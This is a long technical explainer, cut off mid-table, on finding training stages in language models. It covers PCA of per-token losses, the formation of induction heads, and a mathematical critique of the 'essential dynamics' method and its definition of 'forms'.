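# Locating stages of language-model training from per-token losses and essential dynamics

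## Per-token losses and the formation of induction heads

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's parameters over many thousands of steps so that the actual next tokens get higher probabilities. During training, researchers save copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*. A series of checkpoints is the main record of how a model developed.

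Two related methods search a series of checkpoints for stages, or periods of training in which one kind of change dominates. One measures the model's loss on each token of a fixed set at every checkpoint and applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the lists of losses. The other, *essential dynamics*, applies PCA to the model's outputs and studies the shape of the resulting curve. Both methods produce turning points, but a turning point alone does not show what changed, or whether anything did. Testing the methods therefore requires a transition that researchers have dated and explained by other means. The best available example is the formation of induction heads, small copying circuits that appear early in the training of transformer language models with more than one layer.

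### What the average loss hides

The *per-token loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token at one place in one text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training reduces the average of these losses over a very large number of tokens, and most training plots show this average.

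A model's average loss can stay flat while its losses on individual tokens move in opposite directions. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) compared a model's losses on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of a short period early in training. The phrase "The Dursleys" appears several times, and the tokenizer splits it into four tokens. On a later occurrence, the loss on the last token, "leys", fell steeply over the period. In the first "Mrs Potter", the loss on the token after "Mrs" rose, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier cases of "Mrs" and the model now put its probability on "Dursley" again.

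Most of the changes in the passage follow this pattern, with predictions improving where the text repeats itself and worsening where a familiar token has a new successor. A model that had just learned to copy would behave this way. The average loss curve has a small bump at this point, where it briefly falls more steeply, but no one could tell from the bump that the model had learned to copy.

### The copying circuit

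A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, keeps a vector of information at each token's position and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads move information between positions. A head forms a *query* at the current position and compares it with a *key* at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from the key's position to the current one.

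Suppose a text contains the token A, then B, and some way further on A again. An induction circuit raises the probability of B like this:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* working at B's position attends one step back and adds to B's vector the information that A came just before.
2. In a later layer, the *induction head* working at the second A forms a query for positions whose preceding token was A. B's position now carries that information, so it matches.
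3. The induction head copies the identity of B into the prediction.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

A one-layer transformer cannot do this, because in the first layer the key at B's position contains nothing about B's neighbour. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that B and the second A start with no information in common, so one head has to create the link before another can use it. Olsson's group tested this by letting each head blend the key at every position with the key at the position before it, in a proportion learned during training. This supplies the missing information without a second layer. One-layer models with these "smeared keys" learned to benefit from context, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and in deeper models the transition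 came earlier.

The rule has exceptions. According to theoretical work cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), a single layer can do the task if its vectors are exponentially wider. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs in GPT-2 of a different two-layer circuit that uses token positions.

### Two scores that do not use PCA

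The *prefix-matching score* measures how strongly a head attends where an induction head should. To compute it, the tester draws n random tokens, repeats the sequence once and runs the model on the result. Position i in the second copy holds the same token as position i − n in the first, so an induction head at position i should attend to position i − n + 1, which holds the token that followed the first occurrence. The score is the head's attention to that position, averaged over i from n + 1 to 2n. Aoyama and colleagues use n = 50 where the context allows. The tokens are random so that knowing which words usually go together doesn't help the model. Heads fall along a continuum, so the number of induction heads counted in a model depends on the cut-off.

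The *in-context learning score* is a measure of the whole model, defined as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. If a model has a loss of 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, its score is −0.4. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context. Olsson and colleagues say the two positions are somewhat arbitrary but report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. At every model size they tried above one layer, the gain was under 0.15 nats before the transition and about 0.4 after it.

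The score is a difference between two losses, so it can stay flat while both change. The gain held at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, but the loss at token 50 kept falling, and reducing a lower loss by the same 0.4 nats is probably harder. A flat score after the transition is therefore weak evidence that the underlying mechanism stopped changing.

### PCA on three tokens

The table below gives invented losses for three tokens at four checkpoints: a common word ("of"), the repeated "leys", and the misleading "Potter".

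| Checkpoint | "of" | "leys" | "Potter" | Average loss | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2.2 | −2.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5 | −2.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 4 | −4.4 | 0.2 |

Between checkpoints 2 and 3 the average does not move at all, although "leys" drops by four nats and "Potter" climbs by four.

The three losses in a row form that checkpoint's *loss vector*, a point in a space with one axis per token. PCA subtracts each column's mean, then finds the direction along which the four points spread out most. Next it finds the direction at right angles to the first along which they spread out most. Here the first principal component weights "of", "leys" and "Potter" in the proportions 2, 5 and −1 and accounts for 79 per cent of the variance. The second weights them 1, 0 and 2 and accounts for the other 21 per cent.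 A checkpoint's PC score is its coordinate along one of these directions.

A plot of the two scores against each other falls until checkpoint 2 and then rises. The losses on "leys" and "Potter" begin to diverge at that checkpoint, which the average loss does not show.

Neither component isolates copying, though. The first combines the general improvement on "of" with the gain on "leys", because the losses on both tokens fell over the same checkpoints and PCA groups losses that change together. Real applications have the same problem on a larger scale. Olsson and colleagues used vectors of losses on 10,000 tokens, and two components could not capture all the variation in those.

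### Why this transition can serve as a known answer

Researchers can date the formation of induction heads without PCA. Olsson and colleagues used the rate of change of the in-context learning score to identify a window from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Prefix-matching scores rose within the same window, and the loss trajectories in their study of 34 models also pivoted there. Aoyama and colleagues instead fit a continuous piecewise-linear function to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and take the first breakpoint as the moment of emergence.

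Olsson's group also tested for causation by removing induction heads from small attention-only models, which eliminated nearly all of the models' in-context learning. Their evidence for large models is mostly correlational, and with only about 15 checkpoints per model, two events can easily seem to coincide. They also raise the possibility that the model learns to combine layers in general at this point, and that induction heads are one of several results.

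Removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Experiments that change when the transition happens are more informative. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how strongly each training sample contributed to the formation of induction heads in four small models from Pythia, a public series with many saved checkpoints. They then retrained the models on altered data. Removing the most influential samples, at most a tenth of the total, delayed the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. In-context learning shifted with the heads, so the link between induction heads and the in-context learning score holds up under intervention, at least in models of up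 to 160 million parameters.

The date itself is no constant of nature. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with many combinations of batch size B (sequences per update) and context size C (tokens per sequence) and found that the number of training tokens at emergence is close to

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

Adding model size did not significantly improve the prediction. The formula gives about 46 million tokens with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and about 0.8 billion with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Predicted and observed values correlate at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The window of "2.5 to 5 billion tokens" is therefore specific to one laboratory's training setup, and we should not expect it in another laboratory's models.

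Theory does not yet fully match the formula. Muşat and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which three parameters suffice for an induction head. These parameters always emerge in the same order, and the time this takes grows with the square of the context length. In Aoyama's language models, however, induction heads formed after fewer updates when the context was longer. This is probably because the tasks differ. Longer stretches of natural text contain more repetitions to learn from and put more tokens into each update, while a longer context in a pure retrieval task mostly adds distractors.

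Checkpoint spacing limits the precision of any date. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a single-author preprint, Xu (2026) tracked heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each. In Pythia 1B, no head passed the paper's induction threshold (50 times a baseline level of attention) at 1.1 billion tokens, but several did at the next checkpoint examined, 6.3 billion. A separate calibration in the same paper includes step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens), where the strongest head is already at 125 times the baseline. The first head must therefore have crossed the threshold between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, well before the "~6B" in Xu's summary of milestones.

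### How sharp and how single the transition is

The change looks sudden because the circuit's parts are of little use without one another. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy problem in which three quantities, a, b and c, are learned through their product. The gradient for a contains the factor b times c, so when all three start near zero, every gradient is close to zero and the loss plateaus. Once the three have grown a little, they speed up each other's learning and the loss drops. If b and c are instead fixed at their final values, a follows a smooth exponential curve with no plateau.

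Singh and colleagues then applied the same test to a real circuit, in a two-layer transformer that had to label images by copying the right label from its context. They divided the circuit's work into five computations and held some of them in their finished state from the first step of training, a technique they call clamping. With nothing clamped, the transition took about 200,000 iterations. Clamping the whole previous-token layer cut that to about 75,000, but the loss curve still dropped suddenly. The curve was smooth when the model had only to learn copying, and nearly smooth when it had only to learn matching in the second layer. They conclude that three subcircuits interact: the previous-token layer, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the result to the output.

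Using more image classes slowed the matching subcircuit, and using more labels slowed the copying subcircuit. Either delay postponed the whole transition, so induction heads can form late in two runs for different reasons. A single date for their formation thus summarises several smoother processes.

The circuit also consists of more than a single pair of heads. Singh's model developed several induction heads whose effects add up. The strongest reached 98 per cent accuracy alone, and the others together did about as well without it. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) likewise describes two previous-token heads and two induction heads in one small language model.

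The set of induction heads can also change later. In Xu's three models, the heads that first passed the threshold overlapped with the final set by only about a third, and in one model the two strongest early heads lost the pattern entirely. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found more continuity in models that grow by duplicating their own layers, where most of the strongest final heads descend from early ones. The date therefore establishes when the model first has the copying ability, but not which heads will carry it at the end of training.

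A single transition is still a fair description of how models learn plain copying, but not of how they learn tasks that require more than copying. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on several labelling tasks at once, each with its own assignment of labels to items. The item to be labelled never appeared among the examples, so the model had to infer from them which task applied. With three tasks and one head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps, to 30–40 per cent, then about 75, then 100. The attention patterns changed at each step. At first the model did not use the context, then it used the labels in it, and finally it used the pairing of items with labels. With a single task, accuracy rose in one step.

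Adding a second head to each layer smoothed out most of the steps in the accuracy curve, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. This should worry anyone who hopes to find stages from a model's outputs, including per-token losses, because parallel heads can hide a sharp internal change behind a gradual improvement. Minegishi's group did not test whether a finer breakdown of the losses would have made the steps visible again.

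## How checkpoints become a trajectory

A finer breakdown of the losses gives thousands of numbers for each checkpoint, and PCA reduces them to two or three scores that can be plotted. Joining the plotted checkpoints in training order gives the *trajectory*. The two methods differ in which numbers they start from, which checkpoints they analyse together and how they use the trajectory.

### From losses to a path

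Olsson and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each from the dataset, and use the same texts for every checkpoint of every model.
2. Pick one token at random in each text, and keep that choice fixed too.
3. Run a checkpoint on all the texts and record its loss on the chosen tokens. This gives a loss vector of 10,000 numbers.
4. Do the same for all checkpoints and stack the vectors as the rows of one matrix. Twelve small models with 200 checkpoints each give 2,400 rows. Six full-scale models with about 15 checkpoints each go into a separate matrix of about 90 rows.
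5. Find the first two principal components of each matrix, and plot every model's checkpoints on those shared axes.

Step 2 discards 511 of every 512 losses because losses within one text tend to move together. For example, if a text keeps repeating a surname, learning to copy earlier tokens lowers the loss on many of its tokens. Losses on 10,000 tokens from 10,000 texts therefore hold more independent information than losses on the same number of tokens from twenty texts.

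The idea is older than transformers. Olsson's group traces it to *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, in which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) studied how an unsupervised first phase of training helps a network learn later. It also relates to function spaces, in which each point is a whole function. Networks with very different parameters lie close together in such a space if their outputs are similar. Models of different sizes can therefore share a plot, even though their parameters do not correspond, because each model's loss can be measured on the same tokens.

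### Essential dynamics

The name "essential dynamics" comes from protein research. In *Essential Dynamics of Proteins*, Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen (1993) analysed simulations of lysozyme, an enzyme, in a vacuum and in water. They found that a few directions of motion, the "essential" subspace, contained most of the atoms' fluctuations, while motion in the other directions stayed within a narrow Gaussian distribution. Hayward (2023) points out in a review that the technique is PCA under a name that stresses this finding. Neuroscientists also apply PCA to trajectories, as Briggman, Abarbanel and Kristan (2005) did when studying populations of neurons during decision-making.

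Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, brought the name to neural networks. In the first version of their paper, from February 2024, the recipe is:

1. Fix a set of inputs and record the model's outputs on them at many checkpoints of a single training run.
2. Apply PCA to the output vectors and keep the top three components.
3. Smooth each PC score over training with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces every value by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours.
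4. Plot the smoothed curve for each of the three pairs of components, and search it for special points of curvature, the vertices and forms.

The main text defines the output vector as everything the network returns on every input. The language model is a two-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, so 10,000 positions in text would give 50 million numbers per checkpoint. The appendix describes a much smaller vector, with one *logit* (a raw score that the model converts into a probability) for each of 10,000 tokens from different texts, apparently the logit of the actual next token. Training ran for 50,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 10. Most of the paper's analyses used every tenth checkpoint, but the appendix does not specify which set essential dynamics used.

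The same paper applies the method to small transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their context. Here it does use the full output, on 1,024 input sequences at 5,000 evenly spaced checkpoints. Each sequence yields 80 numbers, so a checkpoint's vector has 81,920 entries. Only 8 of the 80 are predictions that count towards the training loss. The other 72 can change without affecting the loss, so a turning point in this trajectory could in principle come mostly from these outputs.

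### The matrix algebra

Let X be a matrix with one row for each of N checkpoints and one column for each of d recorded values, such as token losses. Subtracting each column's mean gives the centred matrix X_c. Its singular value decomposition is

X_c = U S Vᵀ.

The columns of V are the principal components. Each is a list of d weights, one per token, with squares that add up to 1. S is diagonal and holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … in decreasing order, and U has one row per checkpoint. The PC scores are

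Y = X_c V = U S,

so that row i of Y gives the coordinates of checkpoint i, and column k gives the score on component k over training. Component k accounts for this share of the variance:

s_k² / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

Hoogland and colleagues use the transposed matrix, with checkpoints as columns, and compute the components as eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which gives the same result. Their first three components account for 56, 15 and 7 per cent of the variance in the language model.

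A PC score is a weighted sum of centred token losses. The average loss is also a weighted sum, with a weight of 1/d on every token. The usual training curve is therefore a projection of the same path onto a direction fixed in advance, whereas PCA computes its directions from the data.

PCA does not take the order of the checkpoints into account. Shuffling the rows of X shuffles the scores in the same way and leaves the components unchanged, so the order matters only for connecting the points into a trajectory. A plot of one score against another also doesn't show how fast the model changes during training. If the scores stay the same for 20,000 steps, all the checkpoints from those steps fall on the same point.

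Dividing a score by the square root of d gives the root-mean-square shift per token along that component, measured from the run's average. Hoogland's group reports a PC1 score of 109 for the language model at step 7,000, which with d = 10,000 tokens is a shift of about 1.1 logits per token.

### A run with one changeover

Suppose half the tokens improve early in training and the other half late. Each token's loss falls from 6 nats to 2. Tokens in the same group have the same loss throughout training, so one token can represent each group.

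| Checkpoint | Early token | Late token | Average loss | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2.8 | 1.1 |

The column means are 3.2 and 4.8. After subtracting them, the squares in each column add up to 12.8, and the products of the two columns add up to 7.2. PCA therefore needs the eigenvectors of this matrix:

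| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Late | 7.2 | 12.8 |

Because the two groups have the same variance, one eigenvector weights them equally and has the eigenvalue 12.8 + 7.2 = 20. The other gives them opposite weights and has the eigenvalue 12.8 − 7.2 = 5.6. PC1 therefore accounts for 78 per cent of the variance and PC2 for 22 per cent. Here PC1 is the average loss on another scale, and PC2 is the gap between the groups.

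The average loss falls by exactly 1 nat at every step. The trajectory is a V with its point at checkpoint 3, where the early group's loss has stopped falling and the late group's is about to start. The path runs parallel to the early token's axis before that checkpoint and to the late token's axis afterwards. These axes are perpendicular, so the path turns 90 degrees. With 5,000 tokens in each group instead of one, every score would be about 71 times larger, but the shape would be the same. The V may appear upside down because the sign of a component is arbitrary.

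If the late tokens begin to improve before the early ones finish, the corner becomes a curve. The path bends when the relative rates at which tokens improve change, rather than when the overall pace of learning changes. If all tokens keep improving in the same proportions but ten times faster, the loss falls suddenly, but the path stays straight, with wider gaps between the dots.

### Losses or logits

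The loss on a token depends on the correct token's logit and on all the other logits. Adding the same constant to every logit moves the logit vector but leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. A logit trajectory can therefore move while the model's predictions stay the same.

Losses also flatten out as the model becomes confident. If the model is choosing between two tokens and the correct one leads by z logits, the loss is log(1 + e^−z). Raising the lead from 0 to 2 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.13 nats, but the same increase from 2 to 4 lowers it by only another 0.11. PCA on losses therefore gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well, while PCA on logits can still register them. This makes logits better for finding late changes in easy tokens, though some of those changes will hardly affect prediction.

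Neither choice records how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong tokens. A model could switch from one wrong guess to another without changing the loss or the correct token's logit, and detecting that switch would require the full output.

### Centring

The covariance matrix formula that Hoogland's group published does not subtract the mean. Subtracting it is standard in protein work. For example, *Covariance analysis*, a manual page for the widely used simulation package GROMACS, includes the subtraction in its definition.

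In the two-group example, not subtracting the mean would raise PC1's share of the "explained variance" from 78 to 97 per cent, but the increase would reflect only how far all the losses are from zero. The V would still appear, because two components capture all the variation in this example. In real data, the mean would take up one of the two or three components shown.

The published results suggest that Hoogland and colleagues centred their data, although their formula omits this step. Without centring, PC1 would lie close to the average output vector, and nearly all trained checkpoints would score on the same side of zero. But the language model's PC1 score falls from 109 at step 7,000 to −31 at step 17,700. A share of 56 per cent is also low for uncentred data.

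### One run or several

Pooling puts several models on the same axes so that their paths can be compared, but it also changes those axes. Suppose a second model learns the early tokens on the same schedule but never learns the late ones, much as a one-layer transformer never learns to copy. On a pooled plot, the two paths coincide up to checkpoint 3, after which the first path turns while the second model stays at the same point.

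However, PC1's weights change from 0.71 for each group to 0.88 for the early tokens and 0.48 for the late ones, because both models vary on the early tokens and only one varies on the late ones. In a pool of twelve models, a change that only one model undergoes can easily fall outside the top two components. Lasting differences between architectures also count as variance, so a component may describe those differences more than training. Running a separate PCA for each run avoids both problems, but positions on different runs' plots then can't be compared.

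### How the checkpoints are spaced

PCA weights every row equally, so a period with many checkpoints has more influence on the components. If the two-group run continues for 95 more checkpoints in which nothing changes, PC1's share of the variance rises from 78 to 90 per cent, and its weights move to 0.48 on the early tokens and 0.88 on the late ones. This happens because the added checkpoints move the mean to the end of the run, and most of the remaining variance then comes from the checkpoints where the late tokens were still at 6 nats.

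Evenly spaced checkpoints therefore give more weight to long, slow periods. Logarithmic spacing gives more weight to the start of training, where models change fastest, and saves storage. For their regression models, Hoogland's group used evenly spaced checkpoints for essential dynamics and a mix of 190 evenly and logarithmically spaced checkpoints for their other analyses. They warn that sparse checkpoints can make a smooth bend look like a sharp point. Sparse checkpoints can also make a real corner look less sharp. Without checkpoint 3, the 90-degree turn in the example becomes two 45-degree turns.

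### Which tokens go into the vector

The curve depends less on the number of sampled tokens than one might expect. The distances between checkpoints determine the curve up to rotation and reflection, and each squared distance is d times the average squared loss difference over the d sampled tokens. With 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of that average is one hundredth of the standard deviation of the individual squared differences. A fresh random sample should therefore give nearly the same curve, unless a handful of tokens account for most of the movement.

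The kind of text and the positions within it matter far more. If the late group in the example makes up a tenth of the tokens instead of half, PC2's share drops from 22 to 7 per cent, and with one token in a hundred it drops to 0.7 per cent. Other sources of variation would then easily push the changeover out of a two-dimensional plot. Copying is easier to detect because ordinary text often repeats itself. Olsson and colleagues note that the effect of learning arithmetic on the average loss curve would be microscopic, and it would probably not show up in PCA on a random sample of web text either. Anyone looking for a rare skill has to choose tokens that depend on it, and so needs some idea of the skill beforehand.

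A token's position in its text has a similar effect. A random position in a 512-token text has about 255 tokens before it on average, which gives the model plenty to copy from. A sample taken only from the openings of texts would contain few repeats. Olsson's group also computed the average loss at each of the 512 positions and used it to study in-context learning. Each average is far less noisy than a single token's loss, but averaging tends to cancel out opposite changes like those on "leys" and "Potter".

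### Smoothing

Essential dynamics requires smoothing because curvature depends on second derivatives, which small jitter between neighbouring checkpoints would otherwise dominate. Smoothing also changes the shape of the curve. In the example, averaging each score with its two neighbours, with a weight of ½ on the score and ¼ on each neighbour, rounds off the point of the V and moves it from −1.7 to −1.0 on PC2.

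The standard deviation of Hoogland's kernel grows from 50 at the start to 160 at step 30,000 for the language model, and ranges from 15 to 60 for the regression model. The paper gives no unit for these widths. If they are in checkpoints 10 steps apart, the language model's kernel widens from 500 to 1,600 training steps, wide enough to blur events within a thousand steps of each other. If they are in training steps, the kernel is ten times narrower.

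## What a turning point means geometrically

After smoothing, a trajectory has a definite curvature at every checkpoint, and essential dynamics involves finding checkpoints where the curvature behaves in a particular way. Hoogland and colleagues propose that some of these points mark periods when the model moves in a circle around a particular function, which they call a *form*. The geometry behind this idea is classical, but with three principal components, almost every point of a typical trajectory satisfies the formal definition of a form. The procedure for finding forms, taken literally, finds only points where the trajectory stops.

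### Osculating circles and the evolute

The *osculating circle* of a plane curve at a point is the circle that touches the curve there and bends at the same rate. Its radius is the inverse of the curvature, so the circle is small where the curve bends sharply and large where it is nearly straight. As the point moves along the curve, the circle's centre traces a path called the *evolute*.

The centre always moves at right angles to the curve, as fast as the radius changes. Where the radius reaches a minimum or maximum, the centre stops and turns back, which leaves a sharp point, or *cusp*, in the evolute. The matching point on the original curve is called a *vertex*.

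Hoogland's group uses the parabola γ(t) = (t, 1 − t²) as an example. Standard formulas put the centre of its osculating circle at (−4t³, ½ − 3t²) and give these values:

| t | Point on the curve | Centre of the circle | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | (−0.4, 0.84) | (0.256, 0.02) | 1.05 |
| −0.2 | (−0.2, 0.96) | (0.032, 0.38) | 0.62 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.50) | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.96) | (−0.032, 0.38) | 0.62 |
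| 0.4 | (0.4, 0.84) | (−0.256, 0.02) | 1.05 |

The centre rises to (0, ½) and then falls, so the parabola has a vertex at t = 0. Near a vertex the circles hardly change from one checkpoint to the next, so when they are all plotted, they overlap to form a visible ring. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanies the paper, describes the search as drawing the circles, marking their centres and looking for cusps in the evolute.

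### Order of contact

A vertex also has a definition in terms of distance, and the definition of a form builds on it. Take a fixed point Q and follow the squared distance from Q to the curve,

F(t) = |γ(t) − Q|².

The curve has *contact of order* k with a circle around Q if the first nonzero derivative of F is the k-th. Two curves that simply cross have contact of order 1, and tangency gives order 2. The osculating circle has contact of order 3 at an ordinary point and order 4 or more at a vertex.

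For the parabola and a centre (0, q), the squared distance is

F(t) = (1 − q)² + (2q − 1)t² + t⁴.

The t² term disappears only if q = ½, which leaves ¼ + t⁴. The centre is therefore (0, ½), the radius is ½ and the contact is of order 4. A later sentence in the paper mistakenly gives the centre as (0, 1), but that point is the vertex, and the squared distance from it still has a t² term.

The osculating circle fits the curve less closely at an ordinary point than at the vertex. At t = ½ the circle's centre is (−½, −¼), and the squared distance from that centre to the point at t = ½ + h is 2 + 2h³ + h⁴. A step of h = 0.2 changes this squared distance by 0.0176. The same step from the vertex changes the squared distance to the centre of the vertex's osculating circle by 0.0016.

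Authors count contact differently. Uribe-Vargas, in *On Vertices, Focal Curvatures and Differential Geometry of Space Curves*, uses the same count as Hoogland's group. *The geometry of canal surfaces and the length of curves* (2011) uses a count that is one lower, so a vertex has "third order contact". The rest of this section uses the higher count.

Trajectories can also have cusps, which Hoogland and colleagues treat as a limiting case of a vertex, with the centre at the cusp. Their lemma requires both the first and second derivatives of the curve to vanish there, but the first is enough. Measured from the point γ(t₀), the squared distance has second derivative 2|γ′|² and third derivative 6 γ′·γ″ at t₀, and both are zero whenever γ′ is. The paper's proof goes one derivative further than necessary. For example, the standard cusp (t², t³) has a nonzero second derivative at the origin, but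 its squared distance from the origin is t⁴ + t⁶, which is contact of order 4. With this correction, any point where a trajectory comes to a stop counts as a form centred on that point.

### Two definitions of a form

A *form* is a pair (t₀, Q), where t₀ is a training step and Q is a point in the space of the leading principal components, such that the trajectory has contact of order 4 at t₀ with a sphere centered at Q. The *form potential* is the squared distance from the model's outputs to Q.

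A sphere cannot be identified from a two-dimensional plot, so the search for forms uses three plots: PC1 against PC2, PC1 against PC3 and PC2 against PC3. The aim is to find a step at which all three curves have a vertex or a cusp, with a single triple (q₁, q₂, q₃) giving the centre in every plot. A turning point in only one plot is not interpreted, because projection can produce it and, according to the companion post, a random walk can produce similar shapes.

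The paper correctly proves that the second definition implies the first. If the vertices coincide and share a centre, the trajectory has contact of order 4 with a sphere around that centre. The problem is how much each definition requires.

### How a model might circle a heuristic

In many theories of learning, a stage ends when training nears a critical point of the loss, where the gradient vanishes and the loss curve flattens. Hoogland and colleagues did not see clear plateaus in their language model's test loss. They propose that forms are the right generalisation of critical points, with a form being a sort of critical point for part of the data. A toy model illustrates how this could work.

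Divide the test inputs into a set J and all the others. On J there is a *heuristic*, an imperfect solution that the network can reach quickly, such as guessing the next word from the current word alone. The key assumption is that changes to the parameters move the outputs on J towards the heuristic much more readily than they close the remaining gap between the heuristic and the true solution. If the loss is the squared error, its gradient is then close to the gradient of E + S, where

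- E is the squared distance between the model's outputs and the heuristic, on J;
- S is the squared distance between the model's outputs and the true solution, on all other inputs.

The gradient also contains a third term, from the heuristic's errors on J, which is small under the assumption. Suppose also that E falls fast and S falls slowly. At some step t₀, the model has gained all it can from the heuristic and E reaches its minimum, while S is still falling.

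As an invented example, let E = ¼ + t⁴, as for the parabola, and S = 4 − t. Between t = −0.5 and t = 0.5, E stays between 0.25 and 0.3125, while the total E + S falls from 4.81 to 3.81, with a slope of −1 at t = 0. The model keeps a nearly constant distance from the heuristic on the inputs in J, but the loss curve has no plateau there.

The toy model shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. An ordinary minimum is quadratic, which would give E = ¼ + t² and contact of order 2. To get higher-order contact, the model has to assume a flatter minimum, with the first three derivatives all zero, and the fast-and-slow mechanism does not produce one. The model also measures E only on J, whereas the principal components come from all the sampled inputs, including those on which S is still changing. Finally, it uses squared error, which suits the regression transformers, but a language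 model's loss is not a squared distance between logits.

### Why nearly every point is a form

The two derivations below are not in the literature on essential dynamics. They use only the paper's definitions, and a reader can check each line by hand.

Begin with the formal definition. Write d for the vector from γ(t₀) to the unknown centre Q. The radius of the sphere is free, so contact of order 4 requires only that the first three derivatives of |γ − Q|² vanish at t₀:

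d · γ′ = 0

d · γ″ = |γ′|²

d · γ‴ = 3 γ′ · γ″

These are three linear equations for the coordinates of d. In a plane, d has two coordinates, so the equations normally have no solution, and the vertices of a plane curve are worth looking for because they are the exceptions. In three dimensions, d has three coordinates, and there is exactly one solution unless γ′, γ″ and γ‴ lie in a common plane. Almost every point of a typical space curve therefore has a centre that satisfies the definition of a form. More components allow even more centres, and in the full space of 10,000 logits, a typical point has a 9,997-dimensional family of them.

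A helix shows how little the condition selects. Take γ(t) = (cos t, sin t, t), which climbs and turns at a constant rate for ever. At t = 0 the equations give d = (−2, 0, 0), so Q = (−1, 0, 0). The squared distance from Q is

(cos t + 1)² + sin² t + t² = 2 + 2 cos t + t² = 4 + t⁴/12 − …

The t² terms cancel, and the contact is of order 4. Every other point of the helix looks the same after a rotation and a shift, so every point is a form, even though a helix has no turning points.

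This sphere is called the *osculating sphere*, and Uribe-Vargas shows how its centre moves as one travels along a curve. He defines a vertex in three dimensions as a point where the curve has contact of order 5 with the sphere. This adds a fourth equation, so the condition again holds only at special points. The helix has no such vertices, since the t⁴ term never vanishes. One could repair the definition of a form in the same way, but this would require a fourth derivative, which is even more sensitive to noise and smoothing than the third derivative needed for a plane vertex.

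A path can also stay at a constant distance from a point without orbiting it, since it can wander over a sphere in any direction. To count as briefly moving in a circle, it would need contact of order 4 with a circle in space. *Conformal arc-length as ½ dimensional length of the set of osculating circles* (2008) notes that typical space curves have no such points. Since the sphere condition holds almost everywhere on a typical curve, neither condition picks out a handful of milestones.

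### Why an exact match would stop the trajectory

The search procedure asks for more than the formal definition. Suppose that at step t₀ all three plots have a vertex or a cusp, with the same centre (q₁, q₂, q₃). Let g_k = (γ_k − q_k)² be the squared distance from the centre along component k. The vertex in the first plot means that the first three derivatives of g₁ + g₂ vanish. The other two plots give the same for g₁ + g₃ and g₂ + g₃. But

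g₁ = ½ [(g₁ + g₂) + (g₁ + g₃) − (g₂ + g₃)],

so the first three derivatives of g₁ vanish on their own, and likewise those of g₂ and g₃. The first two derivatives give, for each component,

(γ_k − q_k) γ_k′ = 0

(γ_k′)² + (γ_k − q_k) γ_k″ = 0.

These are equations 28 and 29 in the paper. The paper uses only the first to conclude that, at a form, each PC score either equals the centre's coordinate or is stationary. But if the score equals the coordinate, then γ_k − q_k is zero and the second equation reduces to (γ_k′)² = 0, so the score is stationary in that case too. All three components of the velocity are therefore zero, and the trajectory stops.

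A trajectory that moves along PC1 at speed 1 while PC2 and PC3 are momentarily at rest shows why. For it to curve around the centre in the first plot, the PC2 term (γ₂ − q₂)γ₂″ must equal −1 to balance the motion along PC1. In the second plot, the PC3 term must equal −1 for the same reason. The third plot leaves out PC1, so there is no motion to balance and the two terms must add up to 0, but the first two conditions make them add up to −2.

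So a trajectory that is still moving cannot have three vertices or cusps at the same step with exactly one centre. This undermines the main reason for introducing forms, which was to describe milestones at which the model keeps developing. The paper reports no points where the whole trajectory stops, only points where projections of it do. The forms it reports (four in one regression run and two in the language run) must therefore be approximate coincidences.

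### Near matches and tolerance

An approximate coincidence can still be informative, but only if somebody specifies how close it has to be. Sharp bends produce near matches too easily. Consider the path (t, −5t², −5t²) for t between −1 and 1, an ordinary parabola lying at an angle in space. At t = 0 the plots show the following:

| Plot | Feature at t = 0 | Centre |
|---|---|---|
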